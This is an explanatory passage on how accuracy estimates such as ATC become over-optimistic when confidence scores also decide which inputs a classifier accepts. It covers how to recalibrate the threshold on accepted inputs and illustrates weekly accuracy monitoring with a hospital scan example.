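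This estimate tends to be too optimistic if the same probabilities decide which inputs to accept. Suppose every input has a 20% chance of error, but a method predicts 10% for a random half of the inputs and 30% for the other half. The average prediction over all inputs is correct. If the user accepts only the inputs with a 10% prediction, the estimated error rate is 10%, but the actual rate is still 20%.

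ATC has a worse form of this problem. If the user rejects inputs by softmax confidence at the ATC threshold t or a stricter one, every accepted input has a confidence of at least t, so ATC will estimate an accuracy of about 100% whatever the true accuracy is. The user can fix this by choosing a new t using only the ID inputs that the rejection rule accepts. If the rule accepts 950 labelled ID inputs and the classifier gets 60 of them wrong, 60 of the 950 should have a confidence below the new t. The regression method needs the same change, with the average score and error rate of each damaged set computed only on its accepted images.

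A hospital could combine dataset-level estimates with the rejection of individual scans by estimating accuracy each week for all scans and for the accepted ones. It should first test the estimates on labelled data from other hospitals to learn their usual error. If that error is seven points, a fall in estimated accuracy from 92% to 89% could be estimation error, while a fall to 75% justifies having an expert label a sample. If the estimate falls for all scans but not for the accepted ones, the threshold may be filtering out the new errors, which leaves more rejected scans for people to read. The hospital should still label some accepted scans to check this, because their estimated accuracy would also stay high if the classifier were making confident errors.
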